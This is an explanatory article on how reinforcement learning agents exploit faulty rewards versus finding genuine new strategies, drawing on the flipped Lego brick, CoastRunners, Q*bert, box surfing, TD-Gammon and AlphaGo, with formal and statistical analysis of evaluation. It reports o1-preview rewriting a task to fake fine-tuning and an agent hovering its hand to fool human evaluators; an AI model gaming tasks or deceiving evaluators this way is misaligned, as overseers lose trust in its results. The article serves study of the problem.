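# Reward hacking versus novel strategy discovery in reinforcement learning agents

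## Why does reinforcement learning produce both cheating and new strategies?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the highest score. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on, such as a game board, a simulated room or a factory, is its environment. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number called the reward. Many tasks are divided into episodes, such as one game of chess or one attempt to pick up an object, and the environment resets after each one. Nobody shows the agent the right action, whereas in supervised learning, the more common kind of machine learning, a person supplies the correct answer for every training example. Engineers use reinforcement learning when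 they can score success but can't specify how to achieve it.

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. A policy can involve chance, for example by choosing one action 70% of the time and another 30%. Early in training, the policy is close to random, so the agent explores, trying many different actions, most of them useless. Some exploration has to continue throughout training, because an agent that only repeats the best behaviour it has found so far will never find anything better.

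Training aims at the total reward over the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. For a policy $\pi$ this total is the expected discounted return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\right]$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward after the first action, $r_2$ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over all the episodes the policy might produce.

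Suppose a robot arm takes three steps to reach for a brick, grip it and place it, and gets a reward of 1 only at the last step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the return from the start is $0 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 1 = 0.81$. If a quick trick gives a reward of 0.5 on the first step and nothing afterwards, its return is 0.5, so training favours the three-step plan. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the plan's return is only 0.25, so training favours the trick. With $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts. A training method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) deliberately imposes this restriction and adds an evaluator's approval at each step.

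A reward at step three can change what the agent does at step one. In the simplest methods, the training program waits for the episode to end, then makes each action more or less probable according to the discounted reward that came after it. Reaching for the brick earned nothing itself, but a discounted reward of 0.81 followed, so reaching becomes more likely. Other methods learn a value function, which estimates the total future reward to expect from a situation if the agent keeps following a given policy. Once the agent has learned a high value estimate for holding the brick over its target, training can strengthen the actions that lead there without waiting for the reward each time.

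Ordinary reinforcement learning, in either version, adjusts each action according to all the reward that follows it in the episode. This lets it find plans whose first moves look pointless or even mistaken. But the update doesn't take the designer's intent into account, so it treats early steps that set up a fraud the same way as early steps that set up a brilliant win.

### The Lego brick

The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. The proxy reward is the number that the training program computes as a stand-in for the true objective. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward but that the designer would reject if they understood it. A novel strategy is one that serves the true objective and that human experts had not found or would not have predicted.

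In what has become a stock example, Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated arm and three-fingered gripper to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds (*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, 2017). The obvious reward, 1 when the bricks are stacked and 0 otherwise, is about as close to the true objective as a reward can get. But the agent learned nothing from it when it started from the ordinary position, because random movements almost never stack the bricks.

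Popov and colleagues therefore added shaping rewards, which are given for progress toward the goal. The reward is 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick, 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 cm off the table, and the full 1 for stacking it. Further terms grow smoothly as the distances shrink. The arm learned the task with the full set of rewards.

The reward function needed repairs before the arm learned to stack the brick. One version mistakenly based the grasping reward on the height of the brick's bottom face, so the agent learned to flip the brick over, which raised that face. In another version, the arm picked the brick up but never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

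the more telling of the two, since each payment looks sensible taken singly and only the combination goes wrong.

The trained arm stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. Popov and colleagues also succeeded with a reward based only on whether the bricks were stacked, by starting practice episodes partway through a successful attempt. This removed the need for shaping rewards but required a controller that could already do the task.

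In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the flipped brick as their leading example of behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without the outcome its designer intended. They note that a researcher who develops learning algorithms takes the reward as given and asks whether the algorithm can maximise it. The flip is then a good sign, because the agent found an unexpected way to do exactly what the reward specified. The same behaviour, with the same score, is a failure for someone who wants bricks stacked.

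Krakovna and colleagues blame cheating on the task specification rather than the algorithm. A stronger algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss, so improving the algorithm can make the outcome worse even if the reward stays the same. Mistakes can also occur outside the reward formula. They describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulator's physics happened to allow.

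They place the flipped brick at one end of a spectrum of unexpected solutions and move 37 at the other. The Go program AlphaGo surprised human experts with that move in its match against Lee Sedol. They add that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. This seems too strong for the brick, since anyone who watches the video can see that the bricks aren't stacked, but it is more convincing in cases where watching the agent doesn't show which kind of solution it found.

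### How good would a proxy have to be?

The natural response to the flip is to write a better reward. Krakovna and colleagues suggest requiring the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Each requirement closes a loophole. Can a proxy ever be good enough that no amount of optimisation against it can do harm?

Answering that takes a definition, and the field went without a formal one for a long time. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker remarks that people know reward hacking when they see it, and that the difficulty of defining it has held back work on preventing it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered what they call the first formal definition. Two reward functions $R_1$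 and $R_2$ are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward $R_1$ is hackable with respect to the true reward $R_2$ if switching from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ raises the expected return under $R_1$ but lowers it under $R_2$. The pair is unhackable if no such switch exists.

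Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true value 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true value 2). A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher on it while being worse for the owner. Small changes in what the owner wants can make an unhackable proxy hackable. If the true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for every room is unhackable. If the kitchen's value rises to 3, the same proxy becomes hackable, because it ranks the attic plus the bedroom (true value 2.5) above the kitchen alone (true value 3).

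All this assumes that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can decide by tossing a coin, the safe proxy for the attic and bedroom also fails. Cleaning the attic on heads and nothing on tails has an expected proxy reward of 0.5 and an expected true value of 0.5. Cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 and a true value of 1. The coin-toss policy therefore gets the higher proxy reward even though its true value is lower.

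Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. Their result covers any environment with finitely many states and actions, where the reward depends only on the current state and action, and it allows every policy, including those that involve chance. Under these conditions, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value or the two rank all policies identically.

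Expected return is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted, so each reward function has a constant slope over the space of those frequencies. Unless the slopes of the proxy and the true reward point in exactly the same direction, some change in the frequencies raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. When the available policies fill a solid region of the space, a small change of that kind from a policy inside the region reaches another available policy. Considering only policies that score near the top of the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't prevent this, because both sets still contain a solid region.

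The result is more favorable when the list of policies is finite. As long as at least two policies on the list differ in how often they take some action, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. This result does not show how to find such a proxy, and the room for it to differ from the true reward can be tiny. Skalse and colleagues worked through an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. There, a proxy that only removes distinctions made by the true reward could assign equal value to one pair of policies, but assigning equal value to three of them always made the reward constant.

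The theorem proves that a bad switch exists somewhere, but it doesn't show that training will make that switch. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. Under it, a dishwashing reward counts as hackable because some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, though no agent will find that policy while learning to wash dishes. The shaping rewards for the Lego arm would almost certainly count as hackable too, even though the arm learned to stack with them.

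The theorem does rule out a proxy that is simpler than the true objective and still safe under unlimited search. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting the policies available to the agent, controlling the optimisation, or not optimising a reward at all. Each of these narrows or replaces the search that also produces new strategies.

### Two uses of the term

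Since language models became the main subject of this research, people have also used "reward hacking" for behaviour that need not involve a faulty reward in training. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, separates the two uses. In misspecified-reward exploitation, an agent earns high reward during training through behaviour that the developers would have preferred not to reward. Examples include the flipped brick and a chatbot that learns to flatter because the model scoring its answers gives flattering ones higher scores. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task described in its prompt.

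METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found one case of task gaming when it asked OpenAI's language model o1-preview to speed up a program without changing what the program does. The program fine-tunes (further trains) another model. After a few failed attempts, o1-preview rewrote the program to copy a reference model and add random noise to the copy's weights, imitating the effect of training. METR's test did not train o1-preview, so the model had no reward to gain. It gamed a measure described in its instructions.

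Misspecified-reward exploitation and task gaming often occur together, since training that rewards cheating on coding tests will tend to produce a model that cheats on coding tests. But each can occur without the other. Faulty reward can produce flattery, which need not be cheating on any stated task. Conversely, the LessWrong post cites experiments in which models became more prone to task gaming after training on documents about reward hacking, or after training in which every outcome label was correct. Catching a model cheating in a test is therefore some evidence of a faulty training reward, but not proof, and repairing the reward may not stop the cheating. The definition of reward hacking given earlier, which refers to high reward and a designer, fits misspecified-reward exploitation, while "task gaming" is a better name for cheating that falls outside that definition.

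### When the evaluator does not understand

The flipped brick did little harm because the people in charge could see what had happened. An evaluator, meaning the person, group or model that judges an agent's behaviour and supplies reward or approval, can't always see this. Krakovna and colleagues describe an experiment that used human feedback instead of a hand-written formula to train an agent to grasp an object. The agent learned to hover its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping on the screen and fooled the human evaluators.

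For any strategy that earns high reward, it matters whether the strategy serves the true objective and whether the evaluator understands it well enough to know.

| | Evaluator understands the strategy | Evaluator does not understand the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| **Good strategy** (serves the true objective) | The evaluator approves it. Example: the arm lifts the brick and sets it on the other. | The evaluator may take it for an error or a trick, and a veto loses a novel strategy. Example: move 37, as it first looked to experts. |
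| **Bad strategy** (reward hacking) | The evaluator rejects it and repairs the reward. Example: the flipped brick. | The evaluator may approve it, and training then strengthens it. Example: the hand in front of the camera. |

The cases in the left-hand column are ordinary engineering problems. Those in the right-hand column are harder because the evaluator sees a high score but can't reliably tell which row the strategy belongs in. Approving every strategy that scores well means accepting hacks, but rejecting whatever is hard to follow would also eliminate discoveries. Evaluators may not know that they are in the right-hand column. The people who judged the hovering hand, for example, thought they were watching a grasp.

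## What have game-playing agents found when left to maximise the score?

Researchers often test reinforcement learning on games, because a computer can play millions of them and each one produces a score. Many games also have human experts, who can compare an agent's play with how people have traditionally played. Agents trained only on the score have found cheats, sound new strategies and a few tricks that people still disagree about how to classify.

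### The boat that never finished

Most players of the video game CoastRunners think the aim is to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained on those points. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to return just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than a boat can score by completing the course normally.

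OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the score would reflect finishing the race. The agent scored higher than people do, so anyone who read only the scores would have concluded that it was better at racing.

Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets as a shaping reward, like the payments for lifting the Lego brick, and note that shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". In a potential-based scheme, the designer gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, such as the distance covered along the course, and pays the agent only for changes in it. A move from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ earns $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

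$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

In CoastRunners, targets give points again each time they reappear, so a boat can raise its score with every lap around them. Under potential-based reward shaping with $\gamma = 1$, the total shaping reward depends only on the start and end states, so a boat that circles back to where it began receives none.

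### A million points from a bug

Q*bert is an arcade game in which a character hops around a pyramid of platforms and avoids enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks to play it and seven other Atari games. They used an evolution strategy, which searches for a high score as reinforcement learning does, but without working out which actions contributed to it. In each round, the program made 798 copies of a network, added random noise to each copy's weights and let each play one episode. It then formed the next network from a weighted average of the 50 best. Only the total score mattered, so points scored late in the game counted as much as points scored early.

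One of the resulting agents stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right beside it, then jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for a new one, so it kept repeating the cycle. Chrabaszcz and colleagues had let training episodes continue after a death so that agents could learn strategies that span several lives, as this one does.

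Another agent found a bug in Q*bert. After completing the first level, it jumped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. The game didn't advance to the next level. Instead, the platforms began to blink and the score climbed to nearly 1 million. Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't know why. The trick worked in only 8 of 30 evaluation games, which differed slightly in their starting conditions, and the other 22 produced low scores. The best of the three training runs averaged 263,242 points, while the others averaged 16,673 and 5,137. Someone who saw only these averages might think the best run had produced a much better player, even though it scored low in most games.

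The bug is easy to classify, since nobody who wants a program to play Q*bert well wants it to score points from a malfunction. The baiting is harder to classify, because it breaks no rule of the game and a human player might be proud of discovering it. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the same training method found the well-known trick of opening a hole at one side and sending the ball through it to score many points quickly, which people regard as good play. The training method could not distinguish between the three, because each was a way to get more points.

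### Surfing on boxes

The CoastRunners and Q*bert agents exploited points that were only a proxy for playing well. In hide-and-seek, the reward was close to the aim of the game, and the agents exploited the simulated world instead. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step, hiders received +1 when all of them were hidden and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and seekers received the opposite. For the first 40% of each episode, the seekers couldn't move and neither team received any reward, to give the hiders time to prepare. Neither team was directly rewarded for using the boxes or ramps.

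The hiders and seekers trained against each other, so each improvement by one team gave the other a new problem. At first the hiders just ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. About 75 million episodes later, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb into the shelters. Within another 10 million, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there.

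Baker and colleagues expected the sequence to end there. But after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box and "surf" it to the shelter. The simulator let an agent apply a force to itself even when it was not on the ground, so an agent on top of a box could grab the box, push itself forward and take the box along. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their shelter.

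Baker and colleagues count box surfing among the six stages of strategy that are their main result. Later in the paper, they also list it among the "unwanted behaviors" that come from small inaccuracies in the environment, along with hiders leaving the play area behind a shield of boxes. Surfing is a discovery if the aim is to win this particular game, but a hack if the aim is to learn skills that would carry over to physical objects, as Baker and colleagues hoped, because no real box moves that way. Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team hadn't expected surfing and found it exciting.

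Baker and colleagues point out that a team can discover a new skill without its reward changing much, so the reward curve was a poor guide to these discoveries. Surfing also raised the measured movement of boxes only slightly.

### Eurisko's fleets

People had disagreed over a machine's winning strategy long before this. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used his program Eurisko to design fleets for a tournament based on the science-fiction game Traveller. Entrants had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on warships and a thick book of rules to follow. Eurisko used rules of thumb to propose fleets, tested the fleets in simulated battles, and revised both the fleets and the rules of thumb. It was not a reinforcement learning agent. Lenat inspected the results and steered the search, and he claimed more than half the credit.

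The fleet Lenat entered in 1981 consisted largely of slow, heavily armoured ships with many small weapons. Other players thought it was absurd, but it won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat won again with a new design. By his account, they then told him they would abolish the tournament if he entered and won a third time, so he stopped competing.

The fleets were legal, and Lenat saw them as novel strategies because he wanted to win under the published rules. The organisers had written those rules to produce an enjoyable contest between plausible navies, so to them the fleets showed that the rules were a faulty proxy for that goal. Both judgements can be correct, because whether a strategy counts as reward hacking depends on whose objective is used. The story comes mostly from Lenat's own account, so it is more useful as an example of this dispute than as evidence of what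 Eurisko could do.

### Backgammon players change their openings

Backgammon is a clearer case of discovery, because experts who had first played differently came to favour the machine's way of playing. Two players roll dice and race their checkers around a track. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker "hits" it, sending it back to the start.

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. The network estimated the expected result from each position, and the program chose the legal move that led to the position with the best estimate. After each move, training adjusted the network so that its previous estimate came closer to the next one. At the end of the game, the actual result replaced the estimate, so wins and losses came to affect the estimates for earlier positions. No expert told the program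 which moves were good, though some versions received hand-made descriptions of important features of a position. The latest version, 2.1, lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point.

For 30 years, nearly all backgammon experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", moving one checker from their 6 point to their 5 point and risking a hit for the chance to build a strong position quickly. TD-Gammon gave a higher rating to "splitting", which uses the 1 to separate the two checkers furthest from home. In 1992, Robertie published a TD-Gammon analysis that favoured the split. A few top players tried it and won tournaments with it, and by 1995, Tesauro reports, slotting had almost vanished from tournament play.

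The analysis was a "rollout", in which a computer plays the position after each candidate move to the end thousands of times with different dice and compares the average results. Tesauro gives an example from the final of the 1988 World Cup of Backgammon. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4 and made a play that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon agreed with half of it but would have used the other two 4s to advance the rear checkers, giving up what experts considered a better defensive point. In a rollout, TD-Gammon's choice did better than Sylvester's by an average of nearly a tenth of the basic stake, a large difference for one move.

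Judging TD-Gammon's moves by having TD-Gammon play out the games, a method called rollouts, is somewhat circular. A program that trains against itself can also settle on a terrible strategy that seems sound only because its opponent has the same weaknesses, and Tesauro cites cases of this in checkers and Go. He thinks the random dice protected TD-Gammon by forcing it into varied positions. Experts already trusted rollouts for most ordinary positions because of their experience with a weaker commercial program. The best independent evidence for the split is that human players won with it against opponents who had good reason to exploit any mistake.

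### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Territory is easiest to enclose near the edges, so players count lines from the edge inwards. A stone on the third line mainly secures territory, while one on the fourth line gives up a little security for influence over the centre.

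Move 37 of the second game was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally against an opposing stone, on the side nearer the centre, to press it towards the edge. Players often do this to a stone on the third line, because they concede little territory underneath. AlphaGo did it to a stone on the fourth line, placing its own on the fifth. By traditional reckoning, that gave Lee too much secure territory in return for influence that was hard to value.

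The usual figure for how unlikely the move was comes from Google, DeepMind's parent company, which wrote after the match that "based on our data" a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing it. A professional player quoted by Google Arts & Culture traces the figure to AlphaGo's own calculations, so it is a model's estimate and not a count of human games. *AlphaGo*, an earlier Google announcement, says that the program's networks trained on 30 million moves by human experts until they could predict the human move 57% of the time. Such a network can recognise an unusual move, but nobody can check a probability of 1 in 10,000 for a position that has come up once. Google gave the same odds for move 78 of the fourth game, which Lee played three days later and which won him the game.

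AlphaGo could choose a move that it rated so unlikely for a human because human likelihood only guided its search. To pick a move, the program simulated many continuations. At each point in a simulation, it followed the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + u(a), \qquad u(a) \propto \frac{P(a)}{1 + N(a)}$$

Here $P(a)$ is the estimated probability that a human expert would play the move, $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has already tried it, and $Q(a)$ is the average result of those tries. If $P(a)$ is 0.3 for one move and 0.0001 for another, the first starts with a bonus 3,000 times larger, so the search examines it first. Its bonus shrinks with every visit, and after 2,999 visits it equals the second move's initial bonus. From then on, the average results matter more than the human probabilities. As *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* notes, move 37 must have had a very high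 estimated value to overcome such a low prior probability.

Professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, according to *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026). Lee spent about 15 minutes on his reply. In a statement on Google DeepMind's AlphaGo page, he later said he had thought of the program as a machine calculating probabilities until this move convinced him that it was creative.

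Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, calls the move decisive and says that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place to win the game, but he was on the winning side. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) collected professionals' comments during the match, and one of them blamed the defeat on mistakes Lee made when he was short of time. One win can't show how good a single move was in a game of more than two hundred. AlphaGo also won the fifth game, in which a commentator called its play at move 48 a mistake. Hassabis wondered at the time whether that move might have been a creative new idea.

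KataGo, a later and stronger Go program, could give a more direct answer by comparing Black's chances after move 37 with Black's chances after the conventional alternatives. A high rating would show that the move was a good choice in that position, but not that AlphaGo had foreseen the fight a hundred moves later, as the popular story suggests.

### Careless moves by the side that is winning

Unlike Move 37, which looked wrong because people underestimated it, AlphaGo's late moves often looked wrong because they gave away points. Michael Redmond, a professional Go player who reviewed games that AlphaGo played against itself, often saw the winning side lead by 1.5 or 2.5 points with 20 moves left and finish ahead by 0.5, the smallest possible margin.

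Kierulf explains in *Wishful Thinking* that AlphaGo optimises its chance of winning, not its margin of victory. Suppose one move wins 92% of the time, typically by 15 points, and another wins 95% of the time by half a point. A program trained only to win chooses the second. This explains why AlphaGo gives up points to reduce risk, but in some of Redmond's examples it gave up points without making the win any safer. In those positions every sensible move probably won, so the objective did not favour one over another.

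Go players have argued about whether AlphaGo's habit of settling for a small lead is harmless. In the forum thread *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, Bill Spight objected that a small lead leaves less room for a later error. Another player replied that the program's estimate of its winning chances already includes that risk, and Spight answered that the estimate has errors of its own. He has a point, since a few extra points would help protect against those errors.

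Spectators judged AlphaGo by the size of its lead, which is usually a good proxy for the chance of winning, but AlphaGo was pursuing the true objective of winning. During the match, a commentary published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, suggested that this proxy had misled even very strong professionals, who thought the early games had favoured Lee before turning against him. The commentary proposed that Lee's chances may instead have declined steadily while the board still looked even to humans.

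The same objective produced bad moves once AlphaGo was losing. After Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, AlphaGo's position worsened and it began making threats that an opponent could easily refute. Kierulf singles out moves 87 and 161, which lost points or threw away later opportunities. Someone who had learned from move 37 to trust AlphaGo's strangest moves would have been wrong to trust these.

### Why a win settles more than a score

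The whole aim in Go is to win under the rules, so a strange strategy that keeps beating strong opponents is a good one, whether or not anyone can explain it. The points in CoastRunners, by contrast, were useful only as long as collecting them went together with racing, and the agent found a place where it could collect them without racing.

Designers often don't reward the true objective because, as Booth, Knox and colleagues explain, such a reward is usually sparse. The agent seldom receives it and so struggles to learn from it, as the Lego arm did. Board games avoid this difficulty through self-play. When a program plays a copy of itself, one side wins however badly both play, so even a beginner gets informative results. TD-Gammon's first games were random and could last for thousands of moves, but the dice and the rules always brought them to an end. A robot stacking bricks or a boat learning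 to steer has no evenly matched opponent to provide this kind of feedback.

Even in Go, a win is evidence only about the opponents the program has faced, and researchers have since built opponents that beat superhuman Go programs by exploiting their blind spots. The value of a strategy found in hide-and-seek also depends on whether the simulation matches the world people care about. A simulation can reproduce Go exactly because the rules fully define the game. Baker and colleagues wanted skills that made sense among physical objects, but their simulator only approximated how such objects behave.

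### What Go professionals did next

If AlphaGo's unfamiliar moves were good, human players should have been able to benefit from them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, looked for this benefit in more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game. For each human move, KataGo chose a move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after each of the two. The researchers scored the human move at 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so a move that left a chance of winning 3 points lower than KataGo's scored 97.

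The quality of human Go play barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee and other superhuman programs appeared. Shin and colleagues also found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in their data. Such moves tend to come later as the record of past games grows, but after 2016 they began to come earlier.

Novel moves improved more than familiar ones. Before the programs arrived, a novel move scored on average about 0.61 points lower than a familiar one, after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. Familiar moves then improved by about 0.60 points and novel moves by about 1.11, which cut the gap to roughly 0.09.

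Memorising the programs' moves may explain part of the improvement in human play, but not all of it. When Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still improved. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, and by that stage nearly every game is unique. Replies to opponents who had just strayed from KataGo's preferred line improved too. The rise in novelty hardly changed when they added to the historical record 600,000 computer-generated moves dated just before the programs arrived.

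The study is observational, and Shin and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the programs caused the novelty or that the novelty caused the better play. The study also relies on a program, KataGo, to measure the quality of play, though KataGo's evaluations of Go deserve more trust than any human's. Shin and colleagues report that another research group has confirmed the rise in quality. The finding fits a comment Hassabis collected during the match from a professional, who said after the fourth game that players had begun to reconsider moves they used to regard as bad.

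Shin and colleagues also noticed a small rise and fall in the quality of the first ten moves during the 1980s. They speculate that professionals may have found better openings in those years and then dropped them because they couldn't fully appreciate their value.

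## How can an evaluator tell a hack from a discovery?

Evaluators usually notice an unfamiliar strategy because it scored well. But choosing strategies by their scores also favours the ones whose scores are most inflated. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

### How much of a high score is real?

Suppose the proxy score $U$ is the sum of a strategy's true value $V$ and an error $X$:

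$$U = V + X$$

Suppose also that $V$ and $X$ are independent, follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with the same spread, and both average zero. An agent tries many strategies, and one of them scores $s$. Since $V$ and $X$ behave identically, neither is a likelier source of the high score than the other, so on average each contributes half:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = s] = \frac{s}{2}$$

If the spreads differ, the fraction of a score $s$ that comes from true value is $\sigma_V^2 / (\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2)$, where $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_X$ are the standard deviations of true value and error. When $\sigma_X$ is three times $\sigma_V$, only a tenth of a high score comes from true value. The top scorer is still the best choice in this example, though its true value is lower than its score.

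If the errors in a score are heavy-tailed, a high score can carry almost no information about true performance. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential decay. When the sum of two normally distributed quantities is large, both are usually fairly large, but if one is heavy-tailed, a large sum usually comes from a single extreme value of that quantity.

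Suppose an evaluator keeps only strategies that score above a threshold $t$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error in the scores is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the surviving strategies falls back to the average for all strategies as $t$ rises. Selecting the very highest scorers is then no better than choosing at random. If the error is independent and its tail is thin enough, as a normal distribution's is, the average true value of the survivors grows without limit, provided true value has no upper bound.

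A very high score can be evidence of a bug rather than a good strategy, as a crude example shows. Suppose the true values of strategies have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and one strategy in a thousand, regardless of its true value, triggers a bug that adds 100 points to its score. Practically every strategy that scores above 50 has then triggered the bug, and the average true value of these strategies is still zero. The Q*bert agent that scored nearly a million points also got its score by triggering a bug.

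Even if errors have thin tails, a high score may not indicate high true value when the error depends on true value, and Kwa and colleagues concede that independence seems to fail in practice. In one of their examples, true value has a standard deviation of 1. Strategies with true values between −1 and 1 receive errors with a standard deviation of 2, while for all others the proxy score equals the true value. The errors average zero at every level of true value, yet a score of 6 almost always belongs to a mediocre strategy with a large error, because a strategy truly worth 6 is far rarer. As the score rises, the expected true value levels off at no more than 1. Hacks can be worse than this, because the behaviour that inflates the score may itself reduce the true value, as when the CoastRunners boat gave up racing to earn extra points.

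Repeating the measurement removes only errors that vary between trials. Thirty games were enough to show that the Q*bert trick usually failed, but a boat that reliably circles its lagoon will score well every time.

### When does it pay to accept a strategy nobody understands?

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a genuine strategy gains 1, a hack loses 20, and half of the unfamiliar high-scoring strategies are hacks. An evaluator has a check that passes every genuine strategy but misses some hacks. Out of 100 strategies, the 50 genuine ones gain 50 in total and each missed hack loses 20, so the evaluator breaks even if an average of 2.5 of the 50 hacks get through. Accepting the strategies that pass is therefore better than blocking everything only if the check catches more than 95% of hacks. A check that catches 90% lets five hacks through, for a net loss of 50.

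More generally, let $h$ be the proportion of hacks, $G$ the gain from a genuine strategy, $L$ the loss from a hack and $g$ the fraction of genuine strategies that pass. Acceptance pays if the fraction of hacks caught, $c$, satisfies

$$c > 1 - \frac{(1-h)\,g\,G}{h\,L}$$

With $G = 1$, the required catch rate changes as follows.

| Loss from a hack | Proportion of hacks | Genuine strategies passed | Catch rate must exceed |
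|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 100% | 80% |
| 20 | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| 100 | 50% | 100% | 99% |
| 20 | 10% | 100% | 55% |
| 20 | 90% | 100% | 99.4% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 97.5% |

If a hack does no more harm than a discovery does good, as in a casual game, the evaluator can accept strategies with almost no checking. The proportion of strategies that are hacks matters as much as the stakes, and evaluators rarely know that proportion. An evaluator who wrongly rejects genuine strategies must also catch a larger share of the hacks, because fewer gains remain to offset the harm from those that get through.

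Rejecting every strategy is not always the cautious choice, because rejecting a genuine one can do harm beyond the forgone gain of 1 that the formula already counts. For example, a patient may get worse without a treatment that would have worked. If that harm is 4, accepting a genuine strategy is worth 5 more than rejecting it, and the required catch rate in the original example falls from 95% to 75%.

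It is hard to show that a check catches even 95% of hacks. To be 95% confident of that rate, an evaluator must try the check on 59 independently chosen hacks without a miss. The test hacks must also resemble those the agent will find later. If training rewards strategies that pass the check, it will favour the hacks that the check misses.

### Measures kept out of training

The most direct check is a ground-truth score, a more trustworthy measure of success that is kept out of training. For CoastRunners, it could be the number of races finished. In the example with equal spreads, strategies that first scored $s$ would average only $s/2$ on a second measurement with its own independent error, and the drop would show how much of the original score was error.

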